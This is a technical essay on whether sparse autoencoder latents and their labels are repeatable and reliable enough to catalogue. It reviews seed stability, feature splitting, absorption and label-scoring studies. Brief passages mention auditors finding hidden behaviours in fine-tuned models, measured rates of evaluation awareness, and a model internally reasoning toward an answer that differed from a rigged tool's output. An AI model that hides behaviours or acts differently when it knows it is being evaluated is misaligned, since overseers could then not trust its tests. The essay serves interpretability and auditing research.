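Supporters of catalogues object that nobody can review, compare or reuse a one-off reading the way they can a catalogue entry. The essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that readers can't review an NLA's explanations, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced them and the verbaliser may invent the reasoning it is supposed to reveal. Inspectors can reproduce a latent's score exactly, whereas two readings from an NLA will differ in wording and perhaps in substance.

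The objection about comparison is weaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared rates of evaluation awareness across 16 evaluations without a shared list of features. They needed only the same tool, sampling rule and grader each time. However, they could not follow one identified unit from case to case, as a reviewer with a neuron's address can.

The cataloguers have some good evidence of reuse. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using existing descriptions, the passages that made them fire and what they added to the output. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, steered models about as well as trained methods, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Nobody had written the descriptions for these purposes. But classifiers trained on labelled examples usually detected harmful text better than the neurons, which fits the DeepMind team's experience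 that a purpose-built tool works better once people know what they are looking for.

In practice, investigators use both kinds of record. In one case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum, but Opus 4.6 reported 491. NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, a map of which internal features influenced the answer. Those features were SAE latents, and the two that decided the question already had labels, "ends in 91" and "ends in 92".

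## Whether a network has one correct list of features

The latents labelled "ends in 91" and "ends in 92" came from trained dictionaries. Training begins from random weights that depend on a number called the seed, so a run with a different seed might produce a dictionary without these latents. If that happened often, catalogue entries would describe the training run as much as the network. If every run returned the same latents in a different order, it would be reasonable to think that the network has one correct list of features and that the method finds it.

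### Matching latents between runs

A latent's number identifies it only within its own dictionary, so researchers match latents across dictionaries by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. Best matching pairs each latent in the first dictionary with the most similar latent in the second, even if several end up with the same partner. One-to-one matching allows each partner to be used only once, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. The choice makes little difference in practice. When Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the two sets of matched latents overlapped by 98%.

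The threshold for calling two latents "the same" matters more. Most studies use a similarity of 0.7. The research group EleutherAI justified this number in an early post on the grounds that it excluded over 99% of the latents that had different partners when matched by encoder weights than when matched by decoder directions. That was a sensible rule for the dictionaries in the post, but later studies have applied it to other networks. Two latents are very unlikely to reach 0.7 by chance. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports that random directions in 512 dimensions have an average similarity of about 0.035, ignoring the sign. But two latents can point about 46 degrees apart and still count as the same at a threshold of 0.7.

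In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether matched latents have the same effect. Li switched off a latent in a vision network, separately switched off its partner from another run, and compared the two changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the network, layer and dictionary size. None passed when Li shuffled the partners, so the passes were not due to chance.

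Li also found a cheaper check, which compares what the two latents contribute at their own layer and applies the same limit of 0.25. On the first set of test images, it disagreed with the full test for at most 1.3% of pairs in any setting. The formula is:

error = 1 + r² − 2 × r × c × ρ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the directions, ρ is 1 if the two latents' scores always rise and fall in proportion, and r is the ratio of the scores' overall sizes. If c is 0.7 and ρ is 1, the lowest possible error is 0.51, about twice the limit. Even latents whose scores are always proportional need a cosine similarity of about 0.87 to meet the limit. Most studies can therefore count two latents as "shared" even when they are not interchangeable.

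### How many latents come back

The best-known result is from Paulo and Belrose (2025), *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained TopK dictionaries on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both matched it to the same latent in the other dictionary, with a similarity of at least 0.7 on each. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared between two runs.

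The figure was 42% for a dictionary of 32,000 latents on a much smaller model, Pythia-160M. EleutherAI's post had given 53% for a dictionary of the same size on the same layer, so the exact percentages deserve little weight and the trends are more informative. Dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their latents when they were larger or allowed more latents to be active at once. Longer training increased the overlap. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

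Some of these one-off latents had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it fired. The latent matched with it in the other run had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. A reader of the first run's catalogue would have had no reason to suspect that this latent was less repeatable than the others.

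Gerasimov and colleagues measured repeatability for each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active at once. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a match:

reappearance rate = number of runs with a match / 95

The mean was about 75%. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 30%, but the dictionaries were smaller and a match required only similar decoder directions. The team calls a latent stable if it came back in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it came back in at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and about 10% were unstable.

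The team removed latents from the reconstruction, fed the result back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse its predictions became. Unstable latents fire less often than stable ones, at about 0.18% of positions compared with 0.44%, so the team removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still worsened predictions far more. Unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% for stable latents, and GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart from the labels alone with 88% accuracy.

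This is good news for a catalogue, since the entries most likely to disappear describe the least influential latents. But the experiment measured average effects on ordinary text. A safety reviewer may care about a latent that rarely fires, and the experiment doesn't rule out that such a latent has a large effect when it does fire.

Repeatability also depends on the type of SAE:

| SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2 | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
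|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on scores | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The oldest design is the most repeatable and the least accurate. Training TopK for longer reduced its share of unstable features, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

The team also trained dictionaries on an untrained copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the latents were stable, but their automated labels could still score well. A repeatability test can therefore detect a meaningless dictionary that would pass a test of its labels.

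### Two dictionaries for one plane

When a latent from one dictionary is missing from a second, the second dictionary may have lost the information, or it may represent the same information with different latents. For a two-dimensional example of the second case, suppose a network represents the time of day as a position on a circle, similar to Olah's suggestion that the days of the week might form one continuous shape. Midnight is at (1, 0), 6 a.m. is at (0, 1), and the data contain eight times, three hours apart. One training run finds latents for midnight, 6 a.m., noon and 6 p.m., while another finds latents for 3 a.m., 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m.

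| Activation | First dictionary | Second dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Midnight (1, 0) | midnight 1 | 9 p.m. 0.71, 3 a.m. 0.71 |
| 3 a.m. (0.71, 0.71) | midnight 0.71, 6 a.m. 0.71 | 3 a.m. 1 |
| 6 a.m. (0, 1) | 6 a.m. 1 | 3 a.m. 0.71, 9 a.m. 0.71 |

The pattern continues around the circle. Both dictionaries rebuild all eight activations exactly. Over the eight times, each uses a total of 12 active latents, with scores that add up to 9.66. Any loss function based on accuracy and sparsity therefore rates them equally, and the random seed determines which one training produces.

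The example also shows that a small change in the threshold can reverse a study's result. Each latent is 45 degrees from its nearest counterpart in the other run, a similarity of 0.707, so all four latents would count as recovered at a threshold of 0.7 and none would at 0.72. The two runs share the plane that contains the circle, rather than individual latents.

Gerasimov and colleagues think that many unstable latents arise this way. They tested this on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which they confined to a single plane. The other 80 appeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane appeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, they found that the unstable latents from different runs lie in nearly the same subspace (the equivalent of a plane in more dimensions).

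The team acknowledges that this doesn't prove that every unstable latent has the same cause. The result explains much of the instability, but it doesn't yet supply better units to document. By the team's measure, the unstable latents take up 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. In an activation of 768 numbers, as in the smallest GPT-2, the unstable latents would take up about 450 to 500 dimensions. Someone could write a useful entry for a plane that holds the time of day, but not for a subspace of that size.

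### When the answer is unique

Some researchers are more optimistic about finding a repeatable list. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the field should report consistency between runs as routinely as reconstruction error. They propose the average similarity under the best one-to-one pairing:

consistency = (1/n) × sum of |cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)|

Here n is the number of latents, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the directions of the i-th pair. A score of 1 means the two dictionaries contain the same directions, apart from their order and sign.

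They support this with a theorem from earlier work on dictionary learning. Its "spark condition" is that no two different combinations of up to k active latents produce the same activation. If two dictionaries both meet this condition and exactly reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of activations, they must contain the same directions, apart from order and scale. The time-of-day latents break the condition because midnight and noon cancel out when they fire equally, leaving the same activation as when neither fires.

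Real dictionaries are far from meeting the theorem's conditions. They don't rebuild activations exactly, and nobody knows the right k. The varied set contains k × C(n, k)² examples, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents out of n. For the GPT-2 dictionaries above, this number has more than 360 digits. Fewer examples may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

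Song and colleagues' experiments are more useful here than the theorem. The researchers first used artificial data whose true features they knew. When the dictionaries had twice as many latents as there were true features, they matched the true features with a score of 0.95 but matched each other with a score of only 0.77. Several latents could match one feature well, and different runs kept different ones. A latent that appears in one run but not in another may therefore still match a true feature.

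On Pythia-160M, their TopK dictionaries reached a consistency of about 0.80. The average similarity between matched latents was 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most common. Pairs with more similar directions also had more similar labels. A language model rated the labels' similarity of meaning at 8.3 out of 10 for the closest pairs and 1.7 for the most distant.

An average of 0.80 is compatible with the lower percentages from Paulo and Belrose, because an average gives partial credit to pairs that fall below a threshold. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. The disagreement about SAE types is harder to explain. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than the older ReLU design, while Gerasimov and colleagues, like Paulo and Belrose, found the opposite. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) report the suggestion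 that the results differ because the studies had different numbers of dead latents, which never fire.

Song and colleagues also answer the objection that interpretability can be good enough without consistency. They accept this for exploratory work but say that safety claims need a measured level of consistency. That seems right for documentation. An investigator can get an idea from a one-off latent and test it some other way, but a reviewer who relies on a catalogue entry may have no other way to check it.

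### Predicting repeatability from one run

Few developers will train 96 dictionaries to fill in one field. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict from a single run whether a latent is stable. They trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia-70M with three seeds and called a latent stable if it had a match in both other runs. They then gave a simple classifier six measurements of each latent from one dictionary: how often it fires, how strongly it fires, how much the reconstruction worsens without it, the size of its encoder weights, its bias, and how crowded it is. Crowding is the average cosine similarity between a latent's direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary.

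With 64 active latents, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.869, compared with 0.816 for crowding alone and 0.610 for firing frequency alone. Directions in crowded regions were more repeatable than isolated ones, perhaps because every run produces many latents for important subjects. Lim and colleagues had expected the reverse, because a crowded region seems to offer more ways to arrange the latents.

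Most of the matches seem to be real counterparts. A latent in a crowded region could easily have a match above 0.7 that isn't the right one, so the team compared when the latents fired. The scores of matched latents had a typical correlation of 0.90, while the next-best candidate's correlation was at most 0.03.

The classifier also worked on larger Pythia models without retraining. On GPT-2, its AUC was 0.414, worse than guessing, until the team rescaled the measurements to suit the new model, which raised the AUC to 0.772. This is promising for existing catalogues, since their owners could estimate repeatability without training more dictionaries. But the team tested only TopK dictionaries. The entry for latent 10455, the American football latent in Gemma 2 9B, comes from a JumpReLU dictionary, so nobody knows whether the method would work on it.

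Two things suggest that results would be weaker in ordinary use. First, the team excluded latents that matched in only one of the other two runs, and these latents are probably the hardest to classify. Second, all its runs processed the data in the same order, as did those of Paulo and Belrose and those of Gerasimov and colleagues. A developer who retrains a dictionary later may well change the order, and these studies did not measure how much more of the catalogue would then change.

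### Dictionary size and sparsity

Even if every seed produced the same list of features, the engineer would still have to choose the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text. In a larger dictionary, it split into three latents, one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting.

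In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) examined whether any dictionary size would give the correct list. They call units canonical if there is only one such list (unique), it leaves nothing out (complete), and its items don't break down further (atomic). They compared GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents by moving latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one.

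Some of the transferred latents improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction, so they carried information that it lacked. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and no latent in the dictionary with 768 closely matched it. Other transferred latents duplicated information already in the smaller dictionary, which made the reconstruction worse until the team removed the similar latents. The team separated the two kinds with a similarity threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma 2, which is another reason not to treat 0.7 as a natural boundary.

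Larger dictionaries also combined features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can cover them with six latents, two of which fire for a blue square. A larger one can have nine latents, one for each combination, so only one fires for a blue square. The larger dictionary is sparser, so training favours it, but the six latents would describe the network more concisely.

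To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first SAE's latents. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into pieces that included scientists, famous people, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. This is good evidence that the "Einstein" latent isn't atomic, though the pieces may not be atomic either. On average, the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several SAE sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

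The features a dictionary learns also depend on how many latents are active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) used artificial data in which an average of 11 features were active at a time. A dictionary with 11 active latents learned the true features exactly. One with 18 still learned many of them correctly, but some of its latents became mixtures of features. With 5, every latent was affected, because the dictionary merged features that tended to occur together.

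Nobody knows the right number of active latents for a real network because, as Shi and colleagues point out, its true features are usually unknown. Repeatability may not reveal the number. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, TopK dictionaries became steadily more repeatable as the number of active latents fell from 80 to 32. If the right number is higher than 32, two runs could produce the same wrong mixtures of features.

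### What the training objective imposes

Some of these patterns would appear whatever the network was doing. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives the properties a dictionary must have if it minimises reconstruction error plus a penalty on the scores. For any two latents in such a dictionary, each must sometimes fire without the other. Every labrador is a dog, so "labrador" and "dog" can't both be latents with their ordinary meanings. The dictionary can split "dog" into separate breeds, or it can keep a "dog" latent that doesn't fire for labradors, which researchers call absorption. In both cases the catalogue has no entry for dogs in general, but that is not evidence that the network lacks the concept.

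Dorrell also explains why splitting continues as dictionaries grow. In the time-of-day example, the first dictionary needs two latents at 0.71 to represent 3 a.m., a total score of 1.41. A single latent pointing straight at 3 a.m. would have a score of 1 and therefore a smaller penalty. The same is true whenever two latents with different directions combine: a single latent along the result has a smaller penalty. With enough latents, training would therefore give each of the eight times its own, and with data for every minute, the splitting would continue. In the limit, there is one latent for every direction in which the data lie, so making the dictionary larger will not lead to a natural list.

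A third oddity is that a property present most of the time can produce two latents that point in opposite directions. Other researchers had noticed such pairs among frequently active latents. Dorrell shows that, for data that vary along a single line, the objective itself requires a pair when the property is active more than half the time. An engineer who wrote an entry for each latent would document one property twice.

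These results apply to an idealised SAE whose encoder always finds the best scores, so they don't cover every design. But Dorrell also tested the rule about latents that fire only together on a real SAE for GPT-2. There were no violations in about 14 million pairs on the kind of text the SAE had trained on, but there were some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One latent for French loan words, which rarely fires in English, fired widely on French text, including every time a certain grammatical latent did. An entry for it should name the training text, because the latent means something different on other text.

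### Attempted repairs

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and used the 16,384 with the highest reappearance rates as the starting point for a new dictionary. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. This method is the most convincing fix so far because it selects latents that independent runs have found. However, it needs several full training runs, and the further training made some of the selected latents less repeatable.

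*Archetypal SAE* (2025) proposed building each direction as a weighted average of representative data points, to keep the directions close to the data. It reported a similarity of only about 0.5 between TopK dictionaries for the vision model DINOv2, and much better agreement for the new design. Brzozowski and Chung found that the archetypal dictionaries had all started from the same directions. Two runs that start from the same directions and change little will end up similar, so their agreement doesn't show that the data determined the result.

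They separated the two effects by removing the constraint and keeping the shared start. The figures below are average distances between the matched latents of two runs, where 0 means identical:

| Dictionary | DINOv2 | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

The shared start explains the improvement, and the constraint makes agreement between runs worse. Brzozowski and Chung then trained archetypal dictionaries from random starts for 50 million tokens. The distance between runs fell to about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary dictionaries. The original evidence for the constraint no longer holds, but the constraint may still help elsewhere, because they tested only one class of images (rabbits) and one layer of a small language model.

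They also found that a large average activation inflates the measured similarity, because directions built from the activations then all point roughly the same way. The average similarity among the starting directions was 0.36 for the language model and fell to almost zero once the average activation was subtracted. Papers that report a repeatability figure should state whether they subtracted the average.

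The same caution about starting points applies to existing catalogues. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's team that every dictionary in the original Gemma Scope used the same random seed. Agreement among those dictionaries is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among dictionaries trained from different seeds.

Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights. Among latents that remained in use, the share that reappeared in other runs rose from under 2% to about 35%. But most latents fell out of use, and in one dictionary the number still in use dropped from 16,384 to 1,699. If the percentages apply to that dictionary, its number of repeatable latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600, which is a real gain but proportionally much smaller than the rise in the share. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller dictionary without the penalty would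 do nearly as well, but they haven't tested this. Their baseline was also unusually poor. Lim and colleagues found that 64% of latents reappeared on the same layer of the same model, though they used a smaller dictionary and a less strict test.

Another recent paper reports "stability" scores above 98 out of 100, which could easily mislead someone looking for a repeatable dictionary. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, use the word for how well the units within one dictionary can be told apart. Their condition is:

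largest overlap between two units < 1 / (2K − 1)

K is the number of units active at once, and the score reflects how much of the data and dictionary meets the condition. Two perpendicular arrows on a plane meet it perfectly, and they still do after a 45-degree turn, although the new pair shares no direction with the original. Neurons score poorly on this measure, even though their addresses are fixed.

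The measure is still relevant, because units that nobody can tell apart can't satisfy the spark condition. Hu and colleagues' preferred SAE also reconstructed activations more accurately than the alternatives in all eight comparisons. That SAE would be a good one to test with several seeds.

### What to record as an entry's identity

The evidence is against a single correct list that any well-trained SAE would find. It is also against treating latents as arbitrary, since about half of those in the GPT-2 study came back almost every time. An entry's identity field should therefore depend on what recurs:

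| What recurs | What the identity field should contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A single latent | Its direction and encoder weights, with its reappearance rate | Adverbs of frequency, such as "often" |
| A family of latents that split or merge with dictionary size | The members in each named dictionary | Base64 text |
| A subspace | A set of directions that span it | Time of day on a circle |

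The example in the first row comes from Paulo and Belrose, who found a latent for such adverbs in each of two runs. The two latents had a similarity of 0.97 and almost the same label. An entry for a family should state how similar its members must be, because someone has to choose that threshold. For a subspace, the individual latents are only one possible set of axes, and labelling them separately would suggest distinctions that the network may not make.

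A report of the reappearance rate should also state the number of runs, the threshold, and whether the seed, the order of the data or both varied. The rate is still needed when the dictionary file is published, because the file lets others reuse the latent but can't show whether another run would have found it.

The six-neuron group for "an" would need a reappearance rate, measured by repeating the search on different text, but a single neuron doesn't need one because its location in the network is fixed.

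## Whether a description predicts when a feature fires

A reader can know which latent an entry refers to without knowing when that latent fires. For example, the American football latent in Gemma 2 9B has a published direction and encoder, but its labels lead to different predictions about whether it fires on text about a soccer goal. An inspector can test a label by using it to predict where the latent fires, then checking how often the prediction is right.

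### Two ways for a label to be wrong

A unit can fire where its label doesn't apply, or fail to fire where the label applies. Many tests use equal numbers of firing and non-firing examples, which hides how rare firing is.

Suppose a unit fires on 0.2% of tokens. Its label applies to 95% of the tokens where the unit fires and to only 5% of those where it is silent, so the label is 95% right on both sides. Out of 100,000 tokens, the counts are:

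| | Label applies | Label does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 190 | 10 |
| Unit is silent | 4,990 | 94,810 |

The label covers 190 of the unit's 200 firings. But the unit fires on only about 4% of the 5,180 tokens the label applies to, so someone who used the label to predict firing would get about 26 false alarms for each correct prediction. The same label would score 95% in a balanced test. Goodfire's neuron descriptions also scored 95% against random text, but we can't tell from that score how many false alarms they would give in ordinary use.

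A rate of 0.2% is not unusually low. The football latent fires on 0.097% of tokens, and Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, put the share of contexts that activate a given latent below 0.01%. The unit in the example fires on at least half the tokens its label covers only if the label applies to no more than about one silent token in 525. A test with 100 silent examples is too small to measure a rate that low, because even a perfect result would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%.

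### Scoring labels automatically

OpenAI's 2023 project on neurons introduced simulation, a way for a language model to test a label. Paulo and colleagues added two more, detection and fuzzing, which cost less than a fifth as much.

| Method | What the scoring model does with the label | What the score misses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Estimates how strongly the unit fires on each token | Labels that are too broad, because most tests use only passages where the unit fires |
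| Detection | Decides whether the unit fires anywhere in a passage | Whether the label picks out the right token |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether someone has correctly marked the tokens where the unit fires | Whether the label picks out the right context |

Suppose a latent fires on the word "the", but only in legal contracts. The label "the word 'the'" would score well at fuzzing, because the correctly marked tokens are always "the", but badly at detection, because nearly every passage contains that word. The label "legal contracts" would score well at detection, even though it doesn't identify the word that makes the latent fire. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one method.

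The simulation score is the correlation between the estimated and actual strengths. It ignores scale, so estimates that are always half the true value get a perfect 1. A high score therefore doesn't mean the label conveys how strongly the unit fires.

The choice of examples also affects the label. Paulo and colleagues tested labels on 100 passages where the feature fired and 100 where it didn't. The firing passages included ten from each tenth of the range of firing strengths. Labels written only from the strongest firings were concise and good at ruling out passages where the feature was silent, but they failed to predict many weaker firings. Labels written from the whole range predicted more of these, though some became too vague to be useful. A test that used only the strongest firings would have hidden this difference. An entry should therefore state the firing strength above which its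 label holds.

### Whether a score is repeatable

A score would belong naturally in an entry's test field if a second inspector could reproduce it. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested this on about 250 latents at a time from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one part of the procedure at a time and calculated the intraclass correlation (ICC):

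ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within each latent)

An ICC of 1 means that every latent keeps its score when the procedure changes. An ICC near 0 means that the scores don't reliably separate one latent from another, and the team counts anything below 0.5 as poor. The first figure in each cell is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
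|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Examples drawn from one collection | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

The second row is the most worrying. A latent may behave differently on Wikipedia than on computer code, but its score shouldn't change much on a new random sample of the same text. Part of the problem could be that the latents are similar in quality, which would make any ranking of them unstable. Even so, an inspector who repeated the test with new examples could not expect to confirm a particular entry's score.

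Detection was the most stable method overall. Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording of the label changed, so its scores seem to depend on phrasing as well as meaning. This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Paulo and colleagues that fuzzing agreed best with human ratings of 81 labels (correlation 0.69, versus 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection). The two studies used different scoring models, which may explain some of the conflict.

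Average scores were much steadier. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. But SAE designs differed by even less than the noise from the procedure, so a published average is weak evidence that one design gives more interpretable latents than another.

### Latents that miss their own examples

When a latent is silent on a passage that fits its label, either the label is too broad or the latent is erratic. To separate the two, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested latents without using labels:

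1. Collect 15 short passages on which the latent fires.
2. Ask GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new passages with the same property.
3. Run these through the model under study and count how many make the latent fire.

The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages on which it fires. In early trials, the new passages were less likely to make the latent fire when the prompt to GPT-4.1-mini also included the latent's automated label, apparently because some labels were too general.

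The main test used a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million latents. Of 1,347 latents whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) fired on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 (about 2%) fired on no more than a fifth. Most well-labelled latents therefore passed, but a reader could not have identified the others from their label scores. If one of those others were labelled "harmful requests", a safety team using it as an alarm could miss most of the requests it was supposed to catch.

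Poor imitation of the original passages explains little of this result. Annotators who didn't know where each text came from compared 62 of the new passages that failed to activate the latent with real examples, and rated 79% of them "indistinguishable". The figure was 83% for passages that did activate the latent.

Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. These figures probably overstate sensitivity, because Tian and colleagues left out latents that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples and those that often stopped firing when the passage was cut short. In the largest dictionaries, this excluded 79% of latents.

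### Absorption

Some misses have a known cause. In Dorrell's analysis of idealised SAEs, a "dog" latent could fail to fire on labradors. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in real SAEs by studying the first letters of words, where the right answer is indisputable.

In one dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 fires on most words that start with S, but not on "short". Instead, "short" activates latent 1085, which responds to that word and variants such as "SHORT". The direction of latent 1085 matched a probe trained to detect an initial S only about a fifth as well as that of latent 6510, but latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 did on other S words, so it contributed about the same amount of "starts with S". Switching off latent 1085 made the model worse at naming the first letter of "short",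 but had little effect after researchers removed the part of its direction that matched the probe.

The sparsity rule causes this. If "starts with S" and "short" have separate latents, the SAE uses two active latents to represent the word "short". If the "short" latent also includes the "starts with S" direction, the SAE uses only one, and the reconstruction is just as good. Training therefore favours the second solution whenever one property always implies another.

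Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data, in which a general feature was present 25% of the time and a specific one 5% of the time. When the two occurred independently, the SAE learned both correctly. When the specific feature occurred only alongside the general one, the general latent did not fire whenever the specific feature was present, so it would miss a fifth (5% out of 25%) of the cases it should catch. Someone who read only the passages on which it fired would see no mistakes.

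The team found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. The true rate is probably higher than measured, because the test counted only cases where a single latent clearly replaced the general one. None of the SAEs had latents that detected first letters as well as the probe did.

### Good scores from untrained networks

A label can also predict firing well without describing anything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models of various sizes and on copies with random weights. They labelled 100 latents from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing and detection. In many settings, the trained and random networks had similar scores. As a check, they fed a trained network random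 noise in place of each word, and the scores were close to guessing.

The likely explanation is that even in a random network, the same word always starts from the same list of numbers, so an SAE can learn a latent for that word. One latent from the untrained version of Pythia-6.9B fires on "trainers", whether the text is about tennis coaches, medical simulators or Asics shoes. Its label begins "Nouns denoting people who train others", which wrongly implies that the latent fires only when the word refers to people. A latent from another random copy has a label about adjectives of size, but all the examples shown are of the word "small".

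To find what the scores did not capture, Heap and colleagues measured how wide a range of tokens each latent fired on. Only the trained networks had latents that fired on a wide range of tokens and still had accurate labels. Latents also became less tied to single words in later layers of the trained networks, but not in the random ones. The team doesn't claim that SAEs learn nothing from training, and among the smallest models, the random networks scored noticeably worse than the trained ones. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear gap between the trained and random versions of their one-layer model.

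An entry's label score would mean more beside the average score for latents from a random copy of the same network.

### Different text, different meaning

Switching to another dataset can change a neuron's apparent meaning as well as the score. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia, they described events on particular dates, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In novels, they described people taking something out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. Each list alone would have suggested a clear label. Across four datasets, the neurons studied averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

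The same thing happened with directions chosen at random. Two annotators both found a pattern in 82% of the lists for random directions and 80% of the lists for neurons, compared with 14% of lists of randomly chosen sentences. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region of activation space, so the sentences furthest along a direction differ between datasets.

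BERT is an old model, and ten top sentences are weak evidence by current standards. But many catalogue labels still come from the strongest firings in a single collection of text, and van der Ben and colleagues show that the choice of text still matters. This supports testingthewaters's demand for tests on unfamiliar text.

### Reworded sentences

If a label describes meaning, the latent should usually keep firing when someone expresses the same meaning in other words. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how much the 20 most active latents could change at one word when the text before it changed. Their measure of overlap is:

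overlap = latents in both lists / latents in either list

If two lists of 20 share ten latents, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. These are the results for two of the SAEs they tested:

| SAE | Layers | One synonym | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Worst layer | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | Average | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Worst layer | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Average | 0.78 | 0.54 |

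An overlap of 0.05 means only about two of the 20 latents remain. Transcoders did better than SAEs on GPT-2 but worse on Gemma 2 2B.

These results are worst cases, so they don't show how much the list of top latents changes after an ordinary rewording. Ladner and Althoff took the activations of the reworded sentences, drew a box around them and searched the box for the point with the least overlap. Many points in the box match no real input, as with the boxes that Mangal and colleagues drew around trucks. Ladner and Althoff also chose words with many meanings, which are the hardest cases. In their opening example, all four latents with biological labels drop out of the top eight for the word "culture". They attribute this to a change of synonym in a figure, but the appendix shows that it happened at a point found by searching the box. A latent that leaves the top 20 may also still be firing,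 since about 74 latents were active at once in the GPT-2 SAE.

A search shows only that the overlap can fall at least this far. To prove that it cannot fall below a certain level, Ladner and Althoff calculated the lowest and highest score each latent could reach anywhere in the box. A latent is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others could match its lowest score. For layer 6 of GPT-2, they could prove this for only two or three of the 20, even after retraining the SAE to cope with such changes. The retraining cut the proven upper bound on reconstruction error by about 90%, but did little to keep the same latents active.

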